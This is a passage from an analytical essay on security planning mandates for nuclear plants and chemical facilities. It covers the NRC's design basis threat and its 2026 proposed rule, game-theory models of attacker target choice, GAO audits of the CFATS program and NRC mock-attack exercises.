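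Critics argue that this approach lets the industry's budget determine which threats plants must prepare for. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) examined the 2003 revision and found the NRC's process generally logical. The number of attackers in the final version broadly matched what the agency's threat analysts had first recommended. But the analysts had changed other recommendations, including some about weapons, after the nuclear industry objected. NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis of intelligence. GAO still concluded that the process made the NRC appear to have considered what the industry thought it feasible to defend against, instead of the terrorist threat itself.

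An appearance of influence does not prove influence, and people without access to the restricted details cannot check which account is right. There is also disagreement about what the design basis threat is for. If it is a forecast of what terrorists could do, the cost of defending against them should not affect it. If it divides the work of defense between companies and the government, cost is a fair consideration, but the government then has to defend against any threats that companies are not required to handle.

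The clearest omission from the design basis threat is an attack from the air, which the 2007 rule did not add. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and others challenged the omission in court. The NRC argued that stopping hijacked aircraft was a job for other federal agencies, and that it had already ordered plants to prepare for large fires and explosions. In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld the rule. The court decided whether the NRC had acted reasonably, not whether a reactor would survive a crash.

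The NRC addressed aircraft crashes separately from the design basis threat. In June 2009 it required new plants to have design features that would keep the core cooled or the containment intact after a large airliner hit them, and prevent a radioactive release from the spent fuel pool. It rejected proposals to make existing reactors protect against crashes as well (Congressional Research Service, 2012). This may make economic sense, since strengthening a plant is much cheaper before it is built. But it would also give attackers a reason to choose an older plant over a new one.

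### What the 2026 proposal would change

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to revise its reactor security rules "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The NRC published its proposed security rule in June 2026. The proposal leaves the substance of the design basis threat alone, along with the exemption for enemies of the United States and the 50.54(p) test for changing a plan. It would mostly change what licensees must do to meet the threat:

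| Subject | Rule in force | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of confidence | "High assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" |
| Result to prevent | Significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage | A release of radiation above set dose values |
| Armed responders | At least ten on site | A number the licensee works out; police or other outside forces alone, if the Commission approves |
| Searches, lighting and clear zones along fences | Specific methods and levels | The licensee's choice, if it can still detect and assess intruders |
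| Review of the security program | Every 24 months | As often as the importance of each part warrants |
| Tactical drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Audit of the licensee's staff access program | Every 24 months | Every 36 months |

Some of these changes matter less than they seem to. The NRC notes that its commissioners decided in 2016 that "high assurance" already meant the same as "reasonable assurance". Plants that comply with the present rule would already comply with the new one.

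The new definition of the result matters more. A licensee that adopted it would look for "achievable" target sets. A target set is achievable if the design basis attackers could destroy it, nobody could repair or work around the damage in time, and its loss would release radiation above the dose values. If a plant had none, even without counting on guards or operators to act, it would be exempt from the rest of the physical security regulation, but not from the rules on cybersecurity and staff access. The NRC expects new types of reactor, with security built into the design, to use such options most.

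The Union of Concerned Scientists' statement *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the rule would let plants "dramatically weaken" their protection. Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, objects that security forces would no longer have to prevent a release larger than that of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. He also warns that local police have other priorities, might arrive late, and lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists.

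NRC chairman Ho Nieh says in a press release (NRC, 2026) that the present rules reflect "the threats and technologies of the past", and that the new ones would remove unnecessary burden without compromising security. The agency estimates that the whole package, which also relaxes drug testing and other rules, would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate.

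The NRC points out that existing plants could meet the new objective by continuing to prevent core damage, while Lyman is describing the least that the rule would allow. The text supports Lyman on that point, because the proposal replaces a ban on core damage with a limit on how much radiation escapes. How far protection would fall depends on how many plants use the new options and how strictly the NRC checks their analyses.

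The rules on insiders and information would loosen too. Plants would no longer have to repeat credit checks on staff who already have access. If they joined a government service that reports new arrests, they could update the access list for vital areas every six months instead of every 31 days. They could also let authorized staff view Safeguards Information over a network, provided the file stayed on a protected machine and nobody could copy it to another. The NRC argues that the present restrictions do not fit a design basis threat that focuses on non-state attackers. That reasoning would not apply to a developer worried about foreign governments, but network viewing might still be useful there because it lets people use a file without holding a copy.

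The proposal would make protection against theft stricter in one area. Some new reactors need uranium enriched to just under 20%, which is below the threshold for the theft version of the design basis threat. Sites with moderate amounts of this uranium would have to detect a theft promptly and delay anyone trying to remove it in bulk. The Union of Concerned Scientists welcomes this part of the proposal.

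These changes were still proposals in late October 2026. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported on October 28 that a different rule, on test data in license applications, was the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalized under the order. In February, the agency had already dropped three planned rules on protecting spent fuel and a future underground repository, partly because of the order, according to Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026).

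If the NRC adopts the proposal, inspectors will have fewer fixed requirements to check, so the agency will depend more on measuring results. It now leads the mock attacks that measure those results, but Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that it plans to have licensees run them by 2028, with NRC staff observing.

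## What theory predicts when a plan faces an adversary

The company that owns a site writes its security plan and pays for the measures in it. Economic theory predicts that the company will choose too little protection, because it has reason to count only the private cost of an attack, such as a wrecked plant and lost business. *Homeland Security and the Private Sector*, a Congressional Budget Office paper (Farmer 2004), distinguishes this private cost from the social cost, which also includes harm to neighbours and to anyone later attacked with a stolen chemical.

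Suppose a theft from the chlorine warehouse would cost the company $50,000 and people elsewhere $50 million, and a cage and alarm costing $20,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of theft from 2% to 1%. The company would save an expected $500 a year, so it has no reason to buy them, even though everyone else would gain an expected $500,000 a year.

A disaster can cost society far more than it costs the plant's owner. Farmer puts private losses from the Three Mile Island accident at more than $2 billion, but cites a study of an extreme accident near Philadelphia that estimated a cost of about $200 billion and 75,000 deaths within a year. That study assumed a full release, the worst weather and no emergency response. *Chemical Plant Security and Externalities* (Schneier, 2007) cites official figures for 7,728 chemical plants where sabotage or an accident could threaten more than 1,000 people,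 including 106 where it could threaten more than a million. Few owners could pay for harm on that scale, so the prospect of lawsuits does not close the gap between private and social cost.

Farmer also allows that firms may already spend enough, because older safety rules push them to spend and because the government can do some of the work, such as gathering intelligence, more cheaply. The theory predicts the direction of the error but not its size.

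A planning mandate does not change whether the cage is worth its cost to the warehouse company. The company must now write about its open yard, but Coglianese and Lazer's model implies that it will still prefer a plan without the cage unless the regulator can refuse the plan or make ignoring it expensive. The economist Peter Orszag recommended to the 9/11 Commission a mixture of minimum standards, insurance and third-party inspections.

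### When one firm's defence depends on another's

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) adds a second reason for underinvestment. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from an airline that does not. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta and passed uninspected through Frankfurt and Heathrow.

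In their worked example, an explosion costs an airline 1,000. An airline that does not screen has a 20% chance of an explosion from its own bags and a 10% chance of passing a bomb to the other airline. Screening costs 185. The expected costs are:

| | Airline 2 screens | Airline 2 does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline 1 screens** | 185 each | Airline 1: 285; airline 2: 200 |
| **Airline 1 does not screen** | Airline 1: 200; airline 2: 285 | 280 each |

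If airline 2 screens, airline 1 should too, because screening lowers what it pays from 200 to 185. If airline 2 does not screen, airline 1 should not either, because screening would raise what it pays from 280 to 285. The two can get stuck paying 280 each when both could pay 185. This is a good argument for a mandate, since a law that makes both airlines screen leaves both better off. Any fine above 5 for not screening would be enough, because screening would then be cheaper whatever the other airline did.

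The problem is worse on computer networks because a virus can spread to every machine, while a bomb can destroy only one plane. With the same numbers and ten airlines, screening is worth 181 to an airline when none of the others screen. Under Kunreuther and Heal's formula, protecting one of ten linked computers is worth only 77 when the other nine are unprotected, and that value approaches zero as the network grows. A warehouse whose ordering system connects to its customers' systems has the same problem.

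Kunreuther and Heal point out that burglary works differently, because a visible alarm sends the burglar to another house. If a burglar will take 1,000 from one of ten identical houses, each household expects to lose 100, so nobody buys an alarm for 105. If an insurer makes one household buy an alarm, the other nine each expect to lose 111 and buy alarms too, so the ten households together spend 1,050 to prevent a theft of 1,000.

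Hidden protection has the opposite effect, because thieves cannot tell which targets have it. Kunreuther and Heal cite research by Ayres and Levitt on Lojack, a concealed device for tracing stolen cars. Its buyers received less than 10% of its total benefit to society. A mandate for hidden alarms may therefore also protect sites without them, whereas a mandate for fences and cameras may move some thefts elsewhere.

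### Ten ways in

In the airline example, the chance of an attack from a given airline's bags does not depend on what the other airline does. This assumption fits a hazard that strikes at random, but not a thief who compares targets before choosing one.

Suppose a building has ten ways in. An attempt through any of nine has a 1% chance of success, and an attempt through the tenth, a loading door with a faulty sensor, has a 40% chance. An intruder who picks a way at random succeeds 4.9% of the time, which is the average of the ten. An intruder who knows about the door succeeds 40% of the time. The company can now improve the building in several ways:

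| Change | Success of a random intruder | Success of an informed intruder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 40% |
| Halve the nine small risks | 4.45% | 40% |
| Halve the risk at the loading door | 2.9% | 20% |
| Cut the risk at the loading door to 1% | 1% | 1% |

Halving the nine small risks improves nine of the ten scores but does not hinder the informed intruder. A plan listing these improvements would look thorough, and everything in it could be true.

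Most real intruders have partial knowledge. An intruder who can inspect three of the ten ways, chosen at random, and use the best of them succeeds 12.7% of the time. One who can try all ten in turn without getting caught succeeds 45% of the time. In that case, halving the small risks helps only slightly, lowering the figure to 43%.

The general rule is to reduce the value of the attacker's best option. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, proves that a defender who moves first should do this even if the attacker and the defender value the targets differently. For this building, that means spending on the loading door until it is no easier to get through than the other ways in. After that, the informed intruder's chances fall only if the company strengthens all ten.

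The company must also know which way in is weak. If it wrongly believes the sensor works, it will give the door the same 1% as the others, and nobody who checks its arithmetic will notice the error.

### Where the attacker goes next

An attacker can compare different facilities as well as different entrances to the same one. Zhuang and Bier (2007) note that terrorists also choose when to attack and how much effort to spend. Powell (2006), in *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run*, argues that the risk management approach DHS used at the time did not treat terrorists as fully strategic and could therefore put resources in the wrong places. CFATS left room for attackers to switch targets. If a warehouse locked up its chlorine, a thief could try the town's waterworks, which Congress had exempted.

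*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier 2005) shows that a site can be too secure. In its model, the attacker sees the defences at two sites and strikes the one where the chance of success multiplied by the target's value to the attacker is greater. The defender does not know those values.

In a hypothetical example of this effect, a successful attack would cause a loss to the public of 10 at site A and 100 at site B. Attacks on B succeed 30% of the time, and the defender cannot improve that. The attacker is equally likely to value A twice as much as B, or B twice as much as A. If attacks on A succeed 10% of the time, both kinds of attacker choose B, and the expected loss is 30. If attacks on A succeed 20% of the time, an attacker who values A more attacks A instead, and the expected loss falls to 16.

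The owner of site A would not weaken it to protect site B, and a regulator who reviews one plan at a time would have no reason to suggest doing so. Bier finds that defence works better when one decision maker allocates resources across all the sites. A planning mandate leaves most decisions about resources to each site's owner.

Displacement matters more when there are many attractive targets. Bier finds that defenders can reduce the chance of a successful attack at a reasonable cost only if the number of such targets is limited. Displacement should therefore be a smaller problem for the two NRC-regulated sites with weapons-usable uranium than for the thousands of high-risk chemical facilities. Border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations avoid the problem because they protect every site at once when they succeed (Powell, 2007, *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited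 Resources*).

The theoretical advice on secrecy is mixed. Bier finds that a defender does better to make its allocation of defences public. But Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, considers a defender who knows how weak a site is when the attacker does not. Extra guards at a weak site reduce the expected loss from an attack there, but may also reveal the weakness. Powell finds that the defender should generally allocate resources as if it did not know which sites were weak, unless weak sites are easier to improve than strong ones. The two results are compatible in practice, since a company can publicise its guards and still keep its vulnerability assessment secret.

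### The dispute over attack probabilities

Risk analysts often rank possible attacks by multiplying estimates of each attack's probability, its probability of success, and its consequences. The CFATS risk score used the same factors. Brown and Cox argue that this method can mislead a defender even if the estimates stay secret, because the attacker may find out more before choosing an attack.

In one of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from each to 200,000. B looks like the better choice for the attacker, so a defender who follows the usual analysis spends the whole budget on defending against B.

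Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Defending only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. If the attacker's research could change the odds only slightly, defending only against B would be the better plan. The best plan therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, and the three estimates don't include that.

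Past attacks can mislead in the same way. Brown and Cox give invented records for two groups of attackers:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is the easier attack for both groups, and A looks easier in the totals only because elite attackers have nearly always used it. A defender who has only the totals would therefore strengthen the defences against A. If this pushes elite attackers towards B, they will succeed almost twice as often as before.

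Brown and Cox had criticized earlier work by Barry Ezell. In *Letter to the Editor*, Ezell and Collins (2011) objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove the proposed methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, quote these objections and answer that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim.

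Brown and Cox's logic is right, but their examples do not show how often real attackers know enough to reverse a ranking. A regulator with thousands of sites also still needs a way to decide which to inspect first. Brown and Cox recommend choosing defences that limit the worst expected loss across everything the attacker might plausibly know. The NRC's design basis threat is somewhat similar, because it specifies which attacker a plant must defeat and does not require the plant to estimate how likely that attacker is to come.

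### Attacks that never happen

In another version of Brown and Cox's example, the attacker can research both attacks in advance. There is then a 28% chance that the attacker learns neither would work and gives up.

When nobody attacks, it is hard to tell whether security measures were the reason. Kunreuther and Heal tell a story about the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who mounted a fake alarm panel on the outside of his house. He later installed a real alarm and has had no attempted thefts since. Zeckhauser credits the panel, but the real alarm may have deterred burglars, or no burglar may have been interested.

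The same problem arises on a national scale. In *Managing Homeland Security*, a Brookings Institution paper, Shapiro observed that the United States had gone without a terrorist attack since 9/11, but thought it far from clear that the government's efforts were the reason. The threat may have been smaller than officials feared. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* cites past intelligence estimates of as many as 5,000 al Qaeda operatives in the country and argues that events proved such fears unjustified.

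A quiet period is weak evidence that security plans work. Suppose that without plans there would be one serious attempt every ten years on average, at random times, and that plans would halve the rate. The chance of a decade with no attempts is 37% without plans and 61% with them. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the plans worked and a 50% chance that they did nothing should raise the first figure only to 62% after such a decade. Common crimes like car theft provide far more data, but a fall in thefts from protected targets may mean that thieves switched to other targets.

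### Predictions that evidence could test

Two predictions can be tested without counting real attacks. The first is that a plan protects a site better if someone checks it against an attacker with stated skills and equipment than if someone checks only that it is complete. If so, mock attackers should find serious weaknesses in plans that a regulator has already approved, and fewer after the sites fix those weaknesses. If mock attackers rarely find anything that inspectors missed, the problem is smaller than it was in the example of the ten ways in.

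Theory also predicts that a score that adds up security measures will overstate protection, because the nine improved ways in raise the score and the loading door counts for too little. Sites with similar scores should then perform very differently in mock attacks, and a site could raise its score considerably without becoming any harder to rob.

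## What government audits of the chemical program found

A planning mandate achieves little unless the regulator reads the plans and rejects the bad ones. Five years after Congress authorized CFATS, DHS had not approved any plans.

### The 2011 memo

An internal review of the program became public through a leak. In July 2011, DHS appointed a new director and deputy director to the division that ran CFATS and asked them to review the program. They sent a memo to their under secretary in November, and Fox News published it on December 22, according to Security Magazine's *Measuring Industry Progress After CFATS*. The director wrote that the division had approved no security plans and carried out no compliance inspections. At a later U.S. House of Representatives hearing, the chairman said companies had submitted 4,200 plans.

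The director blamed poor planning, weak internal controls and staff who lacked the necessary skills. The freedom that CFATS gave companies also made their plans hard to judge. GAO reported in 2013 that reviewers had no guidance on how to weigh a plan's merits, so they treated the 18 performance standards as prescriptive criteria. The director considered this contrary to the spirit of the law.

The memo was a manager's account, not an audit. The director drew on a staff survey, an internal inspection and direct observation of plan reviews. The under secretary told Congress that the memo lacked context and left out progress. Division officials told GAO that more than 1,600 facilities had removed their listed chemicals after assessing their vulnerabilities. Still, the program had approved no plans. Hess (2011) reported in *DHS Misled Congress About Chem Facility Program, Top Republican Says*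 that Senator Susan Collins, the senior Republican on the Senate homeland security committee, said DHS had misled Congress about the program.

DHS drew up an action plan, and by June 2012 it had completed 38 of the plan's 94 items. Only 6 of the completed items concerned the program's mission, such as checking compliance. The rest concerned staffing and administration.

### Thousands of unread plans

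DHS approved its first 18 security plans in the second half of 2012. About 3,120 more were waiting, and officials expected to approve 30 to 40 a month. GAO estimated that clearing the backlog at that rate would take seven to nine years. The estimate excluded about 900 facilities that did not yet have a final tier, as well as the compliance inspections that could begin only after approval.

DHS started with the highest tiers. According to its *Statement for the Record* (2013), DHS had approved 160 plans by mid-July 2013: 63 in tier 1, 91 in tier 2, 6 in tier 3, and none in tier 4, which held more than half of the facilities.

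The backlog then shrank much faster than GAO had projected. DHS approved about 85 plans a month in 2014, and in April 2015 GAO estimated that DHS would finish the remaining 929 within 9 to 12 months. DHS now had specialists read each plan together as a team instead of one after another. It also let inspectors help companies edit their plans during visits. This probably saved time, but it meant that inspectors might later check plans they had helped to write. GAO did not measure whether the faster reviews were as thorough.

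### What the risk score left out

GAO found in 2013 that the CFATS risk score left out two of its three intended factors, threat and vulnerability, for most sites. DHS used no threat data for the roughly 90% of tiered facilities that it had ranked on the risk of theft. For the other 10%, it used threat data that were five years old, which officials said they had not realized. DHS also treated every site as equally vulnerable, and it counted casualties but not economic damage. The score for a theft site therefore depended only on how many people a thief might harm, so two warehouses with the same chlorine would score the same even if one kept it in a vault and the other in an open yard.

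DHS officials argued that threat data might not be worth the cost because they could not predict where a thief would use a stolen chemical. GAO replied that DHS did use threat data for sabotage, even though it also assumed an attack at an unknown place in those cases. Brown and Cox's work partly supports DHS's position, since estimates of what terrorists will do can mislead a defender.

DHS left vulnerability out of its site rankings because, officials said, companies tended to overstate or understate their weaknesses in their own assessments. Officials still thought the assessment questions were useful because answering them made companies think about security before writing a plan. This distrust of company reports is awkward for the main argument for a planning mandate, which is that companies know their own sites best.

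DHS brought in a new method in 2016, after an expert panel had made 44 recommendations. The new method included a model of economic damage and revised the scoring of threat and vulnerability. GAO reported how the high-risk group had changed by February 2018:

| Change under the new method | Facilities |
|---|---|
| Already known to DHS, and now high-risk for the first time | 889 |
| High-risk before, and now in a different tier | 1,345 |
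| High-risk before, and no longer | 430 |
| New to the program, and high-risk | 265 |

By subtraction, only about 1,000 of the 3,500 high-risk facilities stayed in the same tier. Some had changed their chemical holdings, but DHS also attributed the tier changes to corrections to its method, such as better data on where people live. DHS had therefore probably ranked many sites wrongly for years, and some of the 889 should have had to write a plan much earlier.

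### The explosion in West, Texas

On April 17, 2013, a fire at a fertilizer store in the town of West, Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. The store had never filed the DHS survey, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2013), so DHS had not assessed it. Yet in 2012 the company had reported its chemicals, including 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the state of Texas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Fertilizers*.

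The explosion showed that a company could stay out of the program simply by not filing, even when other authorities knew what chemicals it held. It is not evidence that a security plan failed, because the store had no CFATS plan and, as GAO told Congress, investigators had not established the cause of the fire by that July.

GAO's *Chemical Safety* (2014) reported that DHS had 1,345 facilities in 47 states on its list of ammonium nitrate sites. Spot checks against state records suggested that the list missed as many as two-thirds of the storage sites, according to PBS's *Investigation reveals little oversight of U.S. chemical plants*. Some of the missing sites were legally exempt and had not broken the rules. GAO's *Chemical Safety One Year After Explosion in West, TX* (2014) also cautioned that the counts might differ because the agencies collected them for different purposes.

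DHS's own search gives a better idea of how much the gap mattered. In 2013, it compared its records with the EPA's and wrote to about 3,300 facilities that seemed to have skipped the survey. GAO later reported what became of them:

| Outcome | Facilities |
|---|---|
| Had already filed | 1,571 |
| Said the requirement did not apply to them | 361 |
| Did not file for other reasons, such as having closed | 374 |
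| Had to file a survey | 1,056 |

DHS rated only 24 of the last group as high-risk, with 44 still under review in April 2015. Failing to file was common, but most of the companies DHS caught this way posed little risk by its standards. DHS could not use the comparison to find companies that had reported to neither agency. It also asked every state for a list of chemical facilities, and 14 responded.

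The deaths of so many responders also raised the question of who could see the information DHS did have. In 2018, GAO interviewed 15 local emergency planning committees, chosen from areas with many high-risk facilities. Eleven did not know which sites in their area CFATS covered, and 13 had no access to the program's data on those sites. From a random sample of 347 high-risk facilities, GAO estimated that about 32% held at least one chemical that might be missing from the reports responders relied on. One is aluminum powder, which gives off flammable gas when firefighters spray it with water.

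### Wrong distances

Companies that held toxic chemicals had to report a "distance of concern", meaning how far from the site a released cloud could seriously injure or kill people. DHS used the figure to estimate deaths, but checked it only for sites it had already rated high-risk.

For its 2015 audit, GAO drew a random sample of 475 of the 36,811 facilities that had filed surveys. Of these, 91 held enough of a toxic chemical to matter. GAO recalculated the distance for each of the 91 with the online calculator that DHS had told companies to use. It estimated that 4,173 facilities nationwide, about 54% of those with such chemicals, had reported a wrong distance (95% confidence interval: 2,798 to 5,822). GAO's summary gives the cautious lower end of the range, "more than 2,700 facilities (44 percent)".

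One facility with more than 200,000 pounds of ammonia reported that a cloud of the gas could reach 0.9 miles, when the correct figure was at least 2.4 miles. Because area grows with the square of distance, the cloud could cover about seven times as much ground as the reported distance implied.

Confusion probably played a large part in the errors. GAO estimated that 2,384 facilities had reported too short a distance, which means about 43% of the incorrect distances were too long. If companies had mainly been trying to avoid regulation, almost all of them would have been too short. GAO identified a possible source of confusion in the different rules for calculating the distance. Under the EPA's accident rules, companies can count dikes and enclosures that would contain a leak, but DHS told them to leave these out because it was interested in deliberate releases.

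The practical effect is uncertain because the estimate rests on one facility, the only one in GAO's sample whose risk rating DHS found might be wrong after re-scoring. That extrapolates to 85 facilities nationwide, with a confidence interval of 2 to 543. DHS called the impact extremely minimal, while GAO stressed that several hundred facilities could be affected. DHS also argued that the later vulnerability assessment would influence the final rating, but the 80% of facilities that the survey had screened out never had to write one.

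DHS fixed the underlying problem. In October 2016, it began calculating the distance itself and having staff check surveys by hand. By February 2018, staff had rejected 1,956 surveys, mostly for common reporting errors, according to GAO.

### Late measures and two orders

DHS began compliance inspections in September 2013. GAO analyzed the reports on the first 69 facilities and found that 34 had missed the deadline for at least one measure they had promised in their plans. Inspectors recommended enforcement against one of the 34, but headquarters decided against it. Inspectors recommended only a second inspection for 12 others and neither step for the remaining 21. The facilities needed between three weeks and a year of extra time, and DHS had no written procedure for making sure they completed the measures.

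These facilities were not a random sample, so the share of all high-risk sites that were behind may not have been half. Officials later told GAO that a large number of planned improvements was one factor that gave a site priority, and such sites have more deadlines to miss. GAO also did not rate the missing measures by importance.

DHS's published performance figure did not reflect the delays. DHS counted a security measure as in place once its planned date had passed, and did not correct the figure if an inspector later found the measure missing. It also counted security that companies had installed before joining the program. After GAO objected, DHS began requiring verification before counting a planned measure.

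DHS conducted 3,553 compliance inspections up to May 2018 and issued two corrective orders, both to tier 4 facilities. One was the site with the missing fence and alarm. Its plan also contained no measures to monitor restricted areas, and DHS had apparently approved the plan with that gap, since compliance inspections follow approval. At the other site, inspectors could not confirm that the intrusion alarm worked, and an outsider might have had access to the chemicals without a proper background check. Both sites later complied, according to GAO.

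So few orders could mean that nearly every company followed its plan, that DHS got companies to fix problems without orders, or that it tolerated the problems.

Some evidence supports DHS's own explanation, its "collaborative approach". Inspectors phoned companies before inspections to help them prepare, and DHS also offered separate advisory visits. In its guidance, DHS told inspectors not to recommend enforcement if a company quickly fixed a problem during the inspection. Representatives of 9 of the 11 industry associations told GAO that better communication had helped companies comply, although companies have a reason to favor inspectors who seldom penalize them.

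The earlier audit shows why the number of orders is a poor measure of compliance. Nearly all of the 69 inspections that GAO examined in 2015 are also among the 3,553 inspections. Inspectors found 34 facilities that were behind on their plans, and as of May 2015 DHS had not issued an order to any of them. GAO's 2018 figures cover only the orders, so they can't distinguish a successful cooperative style from weak enforcement. That would require data on how many faults inspectors found and how long companies took to fix them.

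Cooperation may well have worked better than fines for a small company that had misunderstood the rules. But a company that expected advice and extra time had little reason to hurry before the inspector arrived.

### The security score

In 2016, DHS began developing a way to measure how much the program had improved security. It scored each plan under five headings: detection, delay, response and mitigation, cybersecurity, and security management. A company had to state, for example, whether it had a perimeter fence and whether the fence was chain-link, metal or vinyl, and DHS gave each type a number. DHS then combined the five results into one score, which it planned to calculate when the company first submitted its plan and again after approving the plan and completing the inspection process.

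GAO objected in 2018 that a rise in this score would not show how much less vulnerable the site had become. If the chlorine warehouse replaced its chain-link fence with a stronger metal one, its score would rise, but the new fence would not stop a thief who posed as a customer and drove out with a cylinder. The example of the ten ways into a building had the same problem.

DHS program officials told GAO that they had not designed the score to measure risk reduction, and that it was difficult to know how vulnerable a site had been before it joined. This is hard to reconcile with DHS's formal reply, in which DHS maintained that the score did show the program's effect on security and, "by extension", on vulnerability and risk.

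GAO recommended measuring how much each company's security measures reduced the weaknesses identified in its own vulnerability assessment. DHS agreed but warned that it might have to rewrite the regulation and put a heavy burden on companies. The recommendation was still open in April 2020.

Even if DHS had carried out the new measure, the results would have depended on the self-assessments that officials had considered too unreliable for ranking sites. The measure could have shown whether a company had dealt with the weaknesses it reported, but not whether the company had overlooked or concealed others.

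### Cybersecurity

In 2020, GAO audited how DHS checked facilities' computer security. The program's guidance on meeting the cybersecurity standard dated from May 2009, and DHS had no process for reviewing it. Some of the advice was still sound, such as giving each employee only the access their job requires. But chemical companies had increasingly connected the computers that ran their equipment to their business networks, which gave attackers a new route. GAO cited the 2015 attack on Ukrainian electricity companies, in which hackers entered through business networks and reportedly then reached the industrial controls.

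DHS divided facilities into three groups according to how far they relied on networked computers to control or protect their chemicals:

| Reliance on networked computers | Share of facilities | Who could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 76% | Any inspector |
| Partial | 20% | An inspector with extra cybersecurity training, or a cyber analyst from headquarters |
| Significant | 4% | A cyber analyst |

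The program had about 3,300 facilities, of which roughly 130 were in the last group. DHS had 136 inspectors and two cyber analysts. The analysts also reviewed the cybersecurity part of companies' plans. DHS did not systematically record the inspectors' cybersecurity training or skills, and it had no process for judging whether the training improved their work. GAO made six recommendations about the guidance, training and staffing.

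These findings are good evidence that DHS was poorly prepared to judge computer security, but weak evidence about how secure the facilities were. GAO watched the cybersecurity part of an inspection at only two sites. DHS staff picked the inspection reports that GAO read, because their database could not sort reports by how much a facility relied on its computers. A company with good engineers might have been secure despite old guidance, and an inspector without the right training might have missed weaknesses at a company that wasn't secure.

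### What an audit can test

GAO's auditors mostly compared approved plans with submitted ones, reported distances with calculated ones, and promised measures with inspectors' reports. Such comparisons are an effective way to find out whether a regulator is doing its job, and they helped push DHS to replace its risk model and verify companies' data.

The same method cannot show whether an attack would fail. If a company, its inspector and the auditor all overlook a way into the building, the records will not include it. GAO describes no mock attacks that might have exposed such a gap. The number of facilities with an approved plan rose from zero in 2011 to 2,466 in May 2018, but that increase does not show whether a thief's chances of success at those sites fell a great deal or hardly at all.

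## What mock attacks and inspections at nuclear plants show

Since 1991 the NRC has sent teams with simulated weapons into nuclear plants to test whether attackers could get past the plants' defenses. It calls these tests force-on-force exercises.

### How a mock attack works

Each site has a force-on-force inspection every three years. Until the end of 2025 an inspection normally included two mock attacks, and the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for that year sets out the steps:

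1. Inspectors walk around the site, count the guards and learn where they would take up positions.
2. They try out a series of attacks on a model of the site in "tabletop drills", which also cover what the police would do.
3. They use what they have learned to write attack scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command.
4. A mock adversary force carries out the scenarios. One team of guards defends the site, while the normal shift stays out of the exercise and goes on protecting the plant. Electronic equipment simulates the gunfire.
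5. The NRC grades the exercise, and the licensee corrects any serious weakness, with temporary measures in place until a permanent fix is ready.

At a power plant, the mock attackers try to reach and "destroy" a complete target set, such as both of the pumps that can cool a reactor core. At the two sites with weapons-usable uranium, an exercise can also test defenses against theft.

| Grade | What happened |
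|---|---|
| Effective | The licensee showed that it could carry out its protective strategy as its approved plans require |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of a target set (one pump, say) before the guards stopped them |
| Ineffective | The licensee failed to show that it could carry out its strategy |
| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise so much that the NRC could not judge the outcome |

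The NRC grades the plan as well as the guards. If the guards win with tactics that the site's strategy did not include, the NRC can grade the exercise "indeterminate", because the win is weak evidence that the strategy works.

### The tests of the 1990s

In its first program, from 1991 to 2001, the NRC tested each plant about once every eight years. No law required the tests, but every licensee agreed to take part. For GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), auditors read the reports on all 80 evaluations, each of which could include several mock attacks:

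| Site's defenses, according to the NRC's reports | Evaluations | Guards lost at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened for the test | 45 | 10 (22%) |
| As described in the security plan | 35 | 19 (54%) |
| All | 80 | 29 (36%) |

As predicted, mock attackers found serious weaknesses in plans that a regulator had already approved. The plans did worst at sites that relied on them alone. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but sites chose whether to prepare, and those that did may already have had better managers.

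The second row may also include sites that had prepared. The reports recorded extra guards at only 11 evaluations, but an NRC official told GAO that sites used more guards than their plans provided for in 52 of the first 55, with 80% more on average. If the official was right, at least 7 of the 35 sites in the second row also had extra guards, and sites with their usual number of guards may have done even worse than 54%.

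The NRC gave sites up to 12 months' notice of a mock attack, which let them add guards and prepare. Sites could send the extra guards home after the test because the NRC could hold a site only to its security plan, which did not include them. In November 2000 the NRC stopped sites from adding guards or barriers for a test. By then, the Department of Energy was letting its own nuclear facilities strengthen their defenses for mock attacks, but it made them write the improvements into their security plans afterwards and sent inspectors back to check.

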